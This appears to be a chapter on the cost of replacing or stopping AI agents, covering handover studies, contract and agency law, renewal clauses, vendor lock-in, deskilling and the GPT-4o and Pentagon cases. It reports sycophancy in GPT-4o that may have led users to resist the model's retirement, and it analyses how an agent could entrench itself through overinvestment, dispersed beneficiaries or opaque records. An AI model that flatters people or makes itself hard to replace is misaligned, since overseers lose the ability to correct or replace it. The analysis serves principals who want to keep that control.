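A half-finished project binds the principal to a particular agent only if nobody else can take it over. If a successor can, the work done so far is part of the fallback value, F, and the principal can change agents without losing it. Two 2026 experiments tested this with software, both using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects with tests that check whether a fix works.

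In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent partway through 75 such problems and gave its files to a successor. Successors with only the files solved 14 to 24 percent of the problems that were still unsolved at the interruption, depending on the model. With notes or a full log from the first agent, the best results were 24 to 28 percent. Notes and logs reduced effort more consistently than they improved success rates. Successors that had them needed 20 to 59 percent fewer steps than those with files alone, because they didn't have to work out again what the first agent had tried. The models were fairly small and open-weight, so the low success rates are weak evidence of what the best current agents can do, but the reduction in effort is relevant to any handover.

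A principal who is unhappy with an agent will often want to replace it with a better one, but the old work can be a burden. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model started each problem and a stronger one took over. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the stronger model solved 69 percent of the problems when it inherited the files and the full record, and 79 percent when it discarded everything and started again. Including the cheap model's work, starting again cost $0.90 per problem and continuing cost $1.61. The principal should leave out the money already spent, which reduces the costs to about $0.72 for starting again and $1.43 for continuing, or about twice as much. Much of the extra expense came from processing the long record at every step.

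With a pair of OpenAI models, starting again cost $0.51 and solved 84 percent of the problems, while continuing cost $0.36 and solved 68 percent. In both pairs, keeping the files but discarding the record helped, though starting from nothing still solved more. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the record reduced the success rate. Good notes are therefore worth having, but a stronger successor should be free to ignore both the notes and the half-written code.

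Starting again is an easy choice when it costs less than a dollar. Replacing a system that an agent has built over several months costs much more, so the quality of the existing code matters more. *Echoes of AI* (2025) offers some reassurance about that quality. It reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in which some extended programs that other people had written with or without AI assistance. It found no significant difference between the two groups of programs in how long this took or in the quality of the result. But people wrote even the AI-assisted programs, so the finding may not apply to code that an agent has written alone over months.

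The evidence on agents that keep building on their own code is less encouraging. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and in 77 percent of runs the complexity became increasingly concentrated in a few places. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 12 leading models, and scores fell from above 80 percent on isolated tasks to 38 percent on sequences of connected changes. Newer models may do better, but where the pattern holds, each addition makes the next one harder and R falls more slowly than planned. The cost of the last few changes then predicts the cost of finishing better than the original budget does.

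## Contracts, hires and public statements

Even an agent that has built nothing can raise the exit cost, X, by making promises to other people in its principal's name. If the principal withdraws, someone who has relied on a promise may demand money or make trouble. Courts enforce some of these promises, but for others the only penalty for breaking them is damage to the principal's reputation.

### How a program can bind the company that uses it

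In most of the United States, a contract agreed by software counts even if no human has read it. The rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers deals made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. In the Massachusetts version, published by the state's Legislature as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program and a person can also form one. The theory is that the necessary intention comes from whoever set up and used the program.

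Section 14 removes only the objection that no human was involved. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and deals with fraud and mistakes. The Act's special rule for errors mostly helps people who order from a company's program. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 can undo the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error and they report it promptly, return the goods and haven't used them. A company whose own agent makes the same error has no matching right and must usually rely on the general law of mistake.

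The drafters had in mind programs that work within preset limits, such as one that reorders stock when a shelf runs low. They expected that software might one day act more independently and left courts to adapt. An agent that finds its own suppliers and negotiates with them does much more than the reordering program, so a company could still try to argue that the Act doesn't fit, but it would be risky to base a budget on that argument.

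The contract also survives the agent's dismissal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that when a human agent has authority and discloses whom they represent, the contract is only between the principal and the third party. If a purchasing manager retires the day after signing a supply contract, the company still has to take the goods. Desai and Riedl point out that nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

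### Authority that outlasts the mandate

For human agents, the law distinguishes between what the principal has authorized and what outsiders may reasonably believe it has authorized. *Actual authority* covers the principal's instructions and whatever the agent can reasonably infer from them. In an example from Rasmusen (2004), a department store must honour the contracts of clerks its general manager hires, even if nobody told the manager to hire anyone. Desai and Riedl cite a 1999 case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant also covered arranging their housing and transport. An instruction like "run the shop" could therefore authorize many commitments that the principal never thought about.

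*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, it exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances aren't enough. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts, applies the same rule to whether someone is an agent at all. If a stranger emails a supplier claiming to buy for a company, the company owes nothing, but the supplier has a good case if the company has paid that person's last six orders without complaint.

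A principal can withdraw actual authority at any time, even after promising not to, and the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. But apparent authority continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has ordered flour from the same mill every Monday since October. The agent's mandate ends on a Friday, but nobody tells the mill and the agent's email account stays open. If the agent sends another order that Monday, the company probably has to pay for it. The mill's claim would be much weaker if it had known when the mandate ended.

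A principal can't withdraw one rare kind of authority, which the American Law Institute calls a *power given as security*. For example, a company that borrows money may give the lender power to sell its equipment if it doesn't repay. This power protects the lender and, unless the parties agree otherwise, lasts until the company repays the debt or the lender gives the power up. An AI agent is unlikely to hold such a power, since it has no loan or property of its own to protect. But an agent with authority to borrow might grant one to a lender, and dismissing the agent would not affect the lender's power.

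### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Deborah DeMott, who was in charge of writing that restatement, thinks it a mistake to treat AI systems as legal agents. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, reviews DeMott's article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. DeMott describes agency as a continuing relationship between two persons who have both consented to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for losses it causes, so it needs money of its own. A program is not a person, can't consent and owns nothing. DeMott therefore calls agentic AI an "instrumentality", created by its developer and deployed by its user, and considers its ability to work unsupervised legally irrelevant. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, described an apparent consensus that AI systems aren't common-law agents, but noted that some scholars would treat them as "constructive agents"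 or apply more of agency law as the systems become more autonomous.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal that wants to escape a deal made by a human agent usually argues that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded their authority. If DeMott is right that an AI agent is legally a tool, the first argument is correct but doesn't help the company, which is responsible for what its tools do. The second argument is weak because a tool has no authority to exceed. A purchasing program that exceeds its spending limit has malfunctioned, and its user would normally bear the cost. To escape the deal, the company would have to rely on the terms of the contract or show something like fraud, or a mistake that the supplier must have noticed.

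DeMott does leave room for apparent authority, which could help outsiders hold a company responsible for a program it presents as acting on its behalf. Mik doubts that the doctrine is necessary or would often fit, because customers may not see a company and its bot as separate parties. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount. A Canadian tribunal treated the bot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay.

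Others want to keep agency law and adapt it. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that the present rules are inadequate but argues for reworking them. The problem Lee identifies is "shadow principals", which have hidden influence over an agent. On this sort of influence, The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that sets up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also favours applying agency law and updating it over time. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues that courts can use existing rules of agency and attribution without granting AI systems personhood.

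This approach would give a company more ways to get out of contracts its agent made. It could argue that the supplier knew about the agent's $10,000 limit and should not have accepted a $50,000 order. If a retailer had secretly paid to influence the agent, the company might be able to undo the purchase on the ground that the agent was disloyal. But agency law also treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, and DeMott warns that for AI this could cover an enormous amount of information. If the agent had read all 60 pages of a contract, the company could hardly claim that it didn't know about a cancellation fee on page 40.

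The outcome may often be the same whether the bot is treated as an agent or as a tool. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, discusses a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80 percent discount after about an hour of persuasion. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. If the bot is an agent, the business can argue that nobody reasonably believes in a discount that takes an hour to extract from a chatbot. If the bot is a tool, it can argue that the customer must have known the price was a mistake. Both arguments are decent here, but they would fail against a supplier who sold the agent ordinary goods at an ordinary price, which is the more common case and the one that matters for a renewal.

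Blaming the software is getting harder. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) reports that a California statute now prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The statute covers harm, not unwanted contracts, but a principal would be wise to assume that it will have to honour the contracts its agent signs or pay to get out of them.

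### Fees, minimums and renewals

The cost of ending a contract early depends on its terms. If they don't allow for it, a company that withdraws generally owes the other side its losses, minus whatever the other side saved or could reasonably have recovered by finding another customer. That may be much less than the full price. A bakery that loses a standing order for ordinary white rolls can sell them to someone else, but a printer can't resell 5,000 menus with the café's name on them.

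A *break fee* replaces this uncertain sum with a fixed one. American courts won't enforce a fee that is really a punishment, but they will usually enforce a reasonable estimate of the loss. For the principal, a modest fee can be better than no provision at all, since it at least makes X known in advance. (Clauses that let a customer leave without giving any reason are better still.)

*Minimum purchases* can have a less obvious effect on the renewal decision. Suppose an agent agrees to buy 1,000 boxes of stock a month for two years at $20 a box, and the company must pay 60 percent of the price for any box it doesn't take. Four months in, 20,000 boxes remain. Taking them all costs $400,000 (part of R), and taking none costs $240,000 (part of X). The difference is $160,000, or $8 a box, so the company should keep buying as long as each box brings in more than $8. If each box brings in $9, the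 company is right to continue even though it loses $11 a box, and its sales report would still show brisk sales.

Under *automatic renewal*, a contract continues unless the principal cancels it, often several weeks ahead. This reverses the default that makes a mandate useful, which is that it ends unless the principal renews it. Suppose an agent has signed a one-year software contract at $3,000 a month that ends on April 30 and renews for another year unless the company gives 60 days' notice, by March 1. If the company reviews the agent's work in the last week of February, it can leave for $6,000, the cost of March and April. If it waits until the last week of March, when the mandate ends, it owes $39,000 for April and the twelve months after it, even though nothing about the project has changed.

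The law gives businesses limited help with automatic renewal, because most American rules on it protect consumers. New York does cover some business services, such as equipment maintenance. The provider can't enforce the renewal unless it sends a reminder 15 to 30 days before the customer's deadline for giving notice.

The timing of the end dates also matters. Suppose an agent has twelve one-year contracts, each costing $1,000 a month, with no right to leave early. If all of them end on March 31, the company can leave on that date at no cost. If one ends each month, then at the end of any month the other eleven have between one and eleven months left, and leaving would cost $66,000. An agent that replaces each contract as it expires will keep X at that level indefinitely. Staggered dates are often sensible, because they spread out the negotiating and protect the company if prices jump.

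### Hires

When the agent hires people, the exit cost depends a good deal on the country. In California, employment is usually *at will*, so either side can end it at any time without notice. The employer must pay outstanding wages and unused vacation immediately on dismissal. Federal law requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs and closures, but generally only from employers with at least 100 workers. California's version applies to employers with at least 75. Neither California nor federal law requires severance pay in an ordinary dismissal.

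In Sweden, an employer needs objective grounds to dismiss a permanent employee. Closing the business counts, since there is no work left. The employer must still give at least one month's notice, rising to two months after two years of employment and eventually to six months after ten. Swedish law doesn't require severance pay, though collective agreements may provide for it. Some other European countries do require it. In Spain, an employee dismissed for economic reasons gets 20 days' pay for each year worked, up to a year's pay.

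Suppose an agent hires ten people at $4,000 a month each and the principal closes the business a year later. In California, the principal owes nothing for the period after they leave. In Sweden, it owes a month's wages for each employee, plus payroll contributions of about 31 percent, or roughly $52,500 in total. If it closes the business after two years instead, the figure doubles. The legal employer, such as Andon Labs at its café, bears these costs.

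The terms of the job can matter more than the country. If the agent offers each of those ten people a fixed two-year contract with no right to end it early, closing after one year leaves $480,000 in wages owed, less whatever they earn in new jobs. An agent might well have a good reason to offer such terms, since they may attract people who would otherwise stay in their current jobs.

People can also have a claim before they start work. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan*, decided in Minnesota in 1981, a pharmacist accepted a job offer, resigned from his existing job and turned down another offer, and then the new employer withdrew its offer. The job would have been at will, so the employer could have dismissed him as soon as he started, and it argued that it therefore owed him nothing. The court disagreed because he had clearly relied on the employer's promise and it would be unjust to let the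 employer break it. It measured his loss by what he gave up when he left one job and declined another. A California appeals court allowed a similar claim in *Toscano v. Greene Music* in 2004.

The claims of people an agent has hired are hard to estimate at a check-in. A shop assistant who was unemployed when the agent made the offer has given up less than one who moved cities for the job, though both earn the same wages. An agent that recruits quickly may never record the difference. Many principals would be reluctant to dismiss the assistant who moved, even if the law allowed it, and that reluctance makes stopping harder. But if somebody else could manage the same staff, it is not a reason to keep the agent.

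### Public promises

A public announcement can make it embarrassing to stop even when nobody has a legal claim. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down from a public commitment an *audience cost*. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain how a government can make a threat believable. If voters punish leaders who make threats and then do nothing, a public threat gives a leader more to lose by backing down and gives an opponent more reason to take the threat seriously.

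Such penalties are hard to find in historical records, because leaders who expect a large one will avoid backing down. Michael Tomz got around this in a 2007 experiment by asking about 1,100 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to push back the invaders with military force and then did nothing. The outcome was the same, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty grew if the president had escalated further before backing down. Many who disapproved said they were worried about the country's reputation.

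Later work suggests that the experiment overstates how much a promise constrains a leader. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders rarely make such clear threats, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided them.

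Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that the comparison mixes two things people might dislike about the president who made the empty threat, making a threat and failing to carry it out. By adding a president who threatened force and then used it, they showed in 2016 that some people disapprove of the threat whether or not it is empty. For a principal at a check-in, this part of the penalty is like a sunk cost, because customers who disliked an agent's boastful announcement will go on disliking it whether or not the project continues. Only the extra disapproval for breaking the promise belongs in X.

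Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president who backs down loses much less support after explaining that new information has changed the situation. This should help anyone who holds regular check-ins, since they are meant to produce new information. A company can explain that it is closing a service because demand fell short in the first quarter, but only if it is willing to disclose the figures.

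All of this evidence concerns presidents and war, so it may not apply to a shop that promises to be profitable by July. Nobody seems to have measured how much people blame a company for abandoning a promise made by its AI agent. They might blame it less because they think nobody should rely on a chatbot's forecast, or more because the company let a program speak in its name and then disowned it. It is safest to assume that a company loses little by abandoning a vague prediction but a lot by abandoning a specific promise on which people have acted. Abandoning a September opening date for a store, for example, is much more damaging once customers have paid for memberships.

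### Spreading the work

An agent can also make its work harder to stop by giving many people a reason to keep it going. Franklin Spinney, an analyst at the US Department of Defense, described how this happens with weapons programmes in *Defense Power Games* (1990). The first stage, which he called *front-loading*, is to start a programme with a small budget and play down its later costs. The second, *political engineering*, is to spread contracts over as many important congressional districts as possible. By the time the true cost emerges, many legislators have constituents whose jobs depend on the programme.

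Front-loading resembles the low first estimate that Willie Brown recommended for public works. Political engineering, by contrast, changes who bears the cost of stopping, but not the cost to the country as a whole. Cancelling an aircraft may save taxpayers billions in total but only a few dollars each, while a legislator whose district loses 800 jobs may lose an election. Each legislator can therefore have a good personal reason to vote for a programme that most of them privately think is wasteful.

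Spinney was a critic of the system as well as a witness to it, and a wide spread of contracts doesn't prove that anyone planned it. Large aircraft have thousands of parts, and the best suppliers may be scattered. The method doesn't always succeed, either. Lockheed Martin counted suppliers in 44 states for its F-22 fighter, but in July 2009 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to stop buying more, after the defense secretary had campaigned against the purchase and President Obama had threatened a veto.

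Inside a company, departments play the role of congressional districts. Suppose an agent that manages customer data gives the sales team a weekly report, the finance team a forecast and the warehouse a delivery schedule. Each is useful but worth little compared with the cost of running the agent. When the chief executive proposes to end the mandate, the three department heads object, and no department head gains enough from the saving to argue for ending it. The objections deserve some weight, because the departments would lose something useful. The principal should count that loss once, as part of the expected benefit of renewal, and ask the departments what they would pay for the reports from their own budgets.

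### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

AI models already have defenders. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without advance notice, removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the older model as complacent and people-pleasing, and reports that some users had become attached to it.

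Attachment was only one of the reasons users campaigned to keep the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. In 27 percent, the writer expressed some kind of relationship with the model. Other people had built it into their work, and one called losing it without notice a huge blow to business. Paying customers also objected to losing the right to choose their own tools. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts and found that around 11 percent concerned the campaign itself and nearly 10 percent concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

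VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a more troubling explanation from one critic, Terre, who argued that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it had led them to resist its retirement. The model need not have planned this. Training that rewards a model for answers people like will produce users who like it, and some of them will object when it is retired. The argument can also be too convenient for the company, which can use it to dismiss any complaint as a result of the model's flattery. A writer whose working method no longer works has a reasonable complaint, even if the model did flatter them.

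The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since made newer models friendlier and easier to customize. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the remaining support, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and most users couldn't have chosen it. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is a very large number of people.

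This time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. It had used the delay to make stopping easier, by giving people notice and improving the replacement, and most users had moved. GPT-4o wasn't managing a project under a mandate, and its users weren't OpenAI's principals, so the case offers little evidence about suppliers or staff. It does suggest that public pressure is strongest when something ends suddenly and that, unlike a contractual penalty, it can fade within months if people have an alternative.

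The campaign continued after the retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes a proposal by a supporter called BlueBeba, who asked OpenAI to publish the trained model so that others could run it and OpenAI would no longer have to. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. OpenAI planned to shut off the oldest API version on October 23 and the remaining standard versions on January 14, 2027, seventeen months after it first tried to withdraw the model from ChatGPT.

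## Dependence on the agent

The fallback value, F, can fall while the agent works, even if the agent signs no contracts and makes no promises. Suppose a company gives its purchasing to an agent in January and moves its two human buyers to other work. If it dismisses the agent in February, the buyers can return to their old jobs. A year later both have left the company, and only the agent has information about which suppliers deliver late. Dismissing it would now mean spending $30,000 on recruitment and losing perhaps $10,000 a month for three months while new buyers learned the job. F has fallen by $60,000, and the renewal threshold has fallen with it.

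A principal may depend on one model, on one vendor or on automation in general. Andon Labs evidently didn't depend on one model, since it switched the model running its Stockholm café and the café stayed open. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls on them. A business that ran on Fable 5 had to switch models, but it could stay with Anthropic if an older one was good enough. Leaving a vendor is usually harder, because the prices, security approvals and software connections all change. A company with no buyers left on its staff, like the one above, depends on automation in general, because it can't do its purchasing without AI whichever vendor it uses.

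### From many bidders to one

Companies often choose a supplier in a competitive market and then renew the contract in a much less competitive one. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the *fundamental transformation*. UBS's *Oliver Williamson* quotes the economist Oliver Hart, who illustrates it with a coal mine. Any of a country's power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so at first they compete. Once one has built there, the others no longer compete, and the plant would have to pay to ship coal in from anywhere else.

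The plant is what Williamson called a specific asset, one that loses much of its value in any other use. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) pointed out that some assets are specific from the start while others become so during the contract, for instance because workers learn by doing the job. Either way, the buyer may have had many bidders at the outset but has few at renewal. An agent that learns a company's suppliers, products and habits over six months could have the same effect without anybody building anything.

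Hart's mine and power plant depend on each other, so both owners have a reason to be fair. Dependence on an AI vendor is more one-sided. A vendor with thousands of business customers loses little when one of them leaves, while the customer may lose its whole purchasing department.

The weaker party is then open to *hold-up*, in which the other side demands better terms because it knows that leaving is expensive. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated this with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can plead hard times and cut its offer to a little over $3,500. The owner does best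 to accept, even though this means losing almost $2,000 a day from the agreed price.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't find another press by tonight will lose a day's sales, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. A contract only partly protects the publisher, because the threat of delay works even when the publisher would win in court. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally didn't.

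For an AI customer, the cost of switching limits hold-up. Suppose a company pays a vendor $10,000 a month, a rival offers the same service at the same price, and moving would cost $60,000. At an annual renewal, the vendor could ask for almost $15,000 a month, and the company would save nothing that year by leaving. If the company expects to need the service for five years and thinks the increase is permanent, it should leave at any price above $11,000 a month. A company that looks only one year ahead is therefore much easier to exploit.

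Fear of losing future business may also keep a vendor from taking advantage of a dependent customer, and Klein and colleagues considered this a major protection in practice. But a vendor can take advantage of the customer without raising the price. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives the example of a private company that runs a city's water system on a 30-year contract. The company has a reason to neglect the pipes as the contract nears its end if it doubts that the city will renew, and less reason to serve customers well if it is confident of renewal. A principal that tells its vendor early that renewal is a formality likewise gives the vendor less reason to serve it well.

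### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

In the examples so far, dependence is a side effect of doing business. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) model a manager who creates it deliberately. The manager decides how much of the company's money to invest in a line of business. The model assumes that the company can't get this money back by selling the assets, and that the present manager is better at running the business than any likely successor.

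The manager and the board negotiate pay after the investment. The board ignores the money already spent, as it should, and compares what the business will earn under this manager with what it would earn under a successor. The bigger the gap, the more the manager can demand. (The board dismisses a manager who is much worse than the alternative. How much worse depends on how lenient it is.)

A simple version shows what follows. Let the investment be I, and let the business earn m√I under the present manager and n√I under a successor, with m greater than n. The manager's pay is a fraction k of the gap, and the manager also owns a fraction s of the company. The manager then chooses I to make this as large as possible:

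s(m√I − I) + (1 − s)k(m − n)√I

The first term, the manager's share of the company's value before pay, is largest at the level of investment that is best for the company. Investing slightly more than that costs the company almost nothing on balance, but it raises the second term by widening the gap. So the manager invests more. Only the manager's own shares limit this overinvestment, and top managers often own very few.

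Suppose m is 12, n is 10, the manager owns a tenth of the company, and pay is a third of the gap. The results, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | Best for the company | Chosen by the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 36 | 81 |
| Earnings under this manager | 72 | 108 |
| Earnings under a successor | 60 | 90 |
| Manager's pay | 4 | 6 |
| Left after investment and pay | 32 | 21 |

The other shareholders, who own nine tenths of what is left, lose 9.9. The manager gains 0.9 in pay and share value combined. Shleifer and Vishny separate two costs to the owners. Overinvestment reduces the company's total value, and the manager takes more of what remains. The waste can be far greater than the manager's gain, as in this example.

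The larger investment also makes the manager safer from dismissal. With the smaller one, dismissal would have cost the company 8, because it would have given up 72 in earnings, saved 4 in pay and earned 60 instead. With the larger one, dismissal costs 12. The board may realize by now that the investment was a mistake, but the money is spent and this manager is still the best person to run what it bought.

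In this example, F in the renewal rule has risen from 60 to 90, because a successor would also benefit from the investment. The manager is nevertheless harder to replace, because the benefit of keeping the manager has risen faster. A principal who only checks whether the fallback has got worse would miss this kind of dependence. The useful figure is the difference between the work's value with this agent and its value with another.

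Shleifer and Vishny think the model applies to people well below the top of a company. A secretary can devise a filing system that nobody else understands, and a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project that no one else could complete. Managers can also make informal promises to employees and suppliers, who trust the manager personally and may leave when the manager does. Hiring ordinary workers can raise the exit cost, but it doesn't help a manager much because a successor can dismiss them.

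The evidence for the theory is mixed. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies in which companies lost market value after announcing acquisitions, which fits the theory. But they concede that it would be extremely hard to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers invest in whatever they enjoy running.

The motive also applies poorly to AI. An agent draws no salary and owns no shares, although its vendor charges fees and would like to raise them. But the board's position when the mandate ends doesn't depend on the motive. Even if an agent keeps its records in whatever form it reads most easily, without considering its own future, the company still has to compare an agent that can use those records with one that can't.

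### What a successor would lack

Some of what an agent learns may exist only in its memory, such as a supplier's promise on a call to hold a price until June, or a customer's habit of paying late but always paying. A successor could not discover the supplier's promise by studying the files. The software handovers described earlier were easier because the successor could read the code and run the tests.

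In one respect, an agent should be easier to replace than a person. A manager who resigns takes most of what they know with them, but a company can copy an agent's memory if it has access to it. The copy may be of little use if the vendor keeps the memory in its own format, or if the notes mean little to anybody else. An agent's memory is also unreliable. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, lost track of its own attendance policy, so a principal shouldn't assume that an agent still has the knowledge that seems to make it indispensable.

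The company's own procedures can tie it to an agent even more firmly. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, compares AI vendors with the database company Oracle. Most databases use a standard language called SQL, and Oracle added its own language, PL/SQL, which did more and ran faster. Customers spent decades writing their business rules in PL/SQL. When they wanted to leave, they could keep their standard SQL but had to rewrite everything else. The mechanism is real, although Messer has AI businesses to promote and the comparison is part of a sales pitch. A company that has spent a year refining its instructions, templates and checks around how one model behaves would similarly have to rewrite them to switch to another.

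A company can limit its dependence on the agent by sticking to standard formats and general instructions. Williamson noted that buyers can often redesign what they order to depend less on one supplier, though it then performs somewhat worse. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the company is to leave. Work that is 5 percent worse every month is a lot to accept for a fallback the company will probably never use.

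A third party can also make the investment worthless. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models an agent that works inside a customer's account on a platform such as an online shop. After the customer and the agent's provider have spent time adapting to the platform, it can shut out automated users or demand a share of the gains. Because they expect this, they invest too little. A right to use agents would protect their investment but leave the platform and its other users with some of the risks. Zhang and Xu favour protecting only agents that meet certified safety standards. Their simulations illustrate the argument but don't measure any real dispute. For a principal, this means that F and B can both collapse because of a third party's decision.

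### Lost skills and dismissed staff

When the fallback is a human, it matters whether people can still do the work. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Afterwards, the doctors used it on some days and worked without it on others.

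Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference remained after adjusting for factors such as the patients' age and sex. The worry is that the doctors had come to rely on the system to direct their attention.

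The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a specialist in medical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired doctors may have missed more. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, even though such systems have generally helped in randomized trials.

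Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, and they might quickly recover their attentiveness if the system disappeared. The difference matters for a renewal decision because a fallback that needs two weeks of practice is much more useful than one that needs two years of training.

People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in research for Anthropic published in January 2026, ran a randomized experiment in which 52 developers, mostly junior, learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67 percent. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance. Developers who asked it to explain things did better on the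 quiz than those who had it write the code. The experiment was a single short session, so it can't show what happens over months. But a company that plans to fall back on its own developers should check whether they understand the agent's code, not just whether they approved it.

Dismissing the staff is a more direct way to lose the fallback. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, then reversed the cuts within weeks and apologized. The union said calls had been increasing. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

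Both companies got people back, which suggests that replacing staff with AI need not be permanent. Customer service jobs are relatively easy to refill, though, because many people can do them after a few weeks of training. The bank also changed its mind before most of the staff could have settled elsewhere. Two buyers who had dealt with the same suppliers for 15 years would be harder to replace.

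### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to replace an AI vendor it had not planned to lose. In late 2024 Anthropic's Claude had become the first AI model cleared for the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* It was still the only one available there in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), though other reporting mentioned a second, less capable model. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on a right to any lawful use.

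On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and announced a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. On March 6 the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, by September 2, according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said he had warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the reliance on a single provider. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the prospect of having no alternative was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership".

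Most early estimates suggested that replacing Anthropic's tools would be slow. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reported that, in February, people familiar with the dispute expected the military to wait at least three months for a comparable tool on its classified networks and perhaps a year or more to replace the capability. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products used in operations in Iran. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs a security company that works for the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months.

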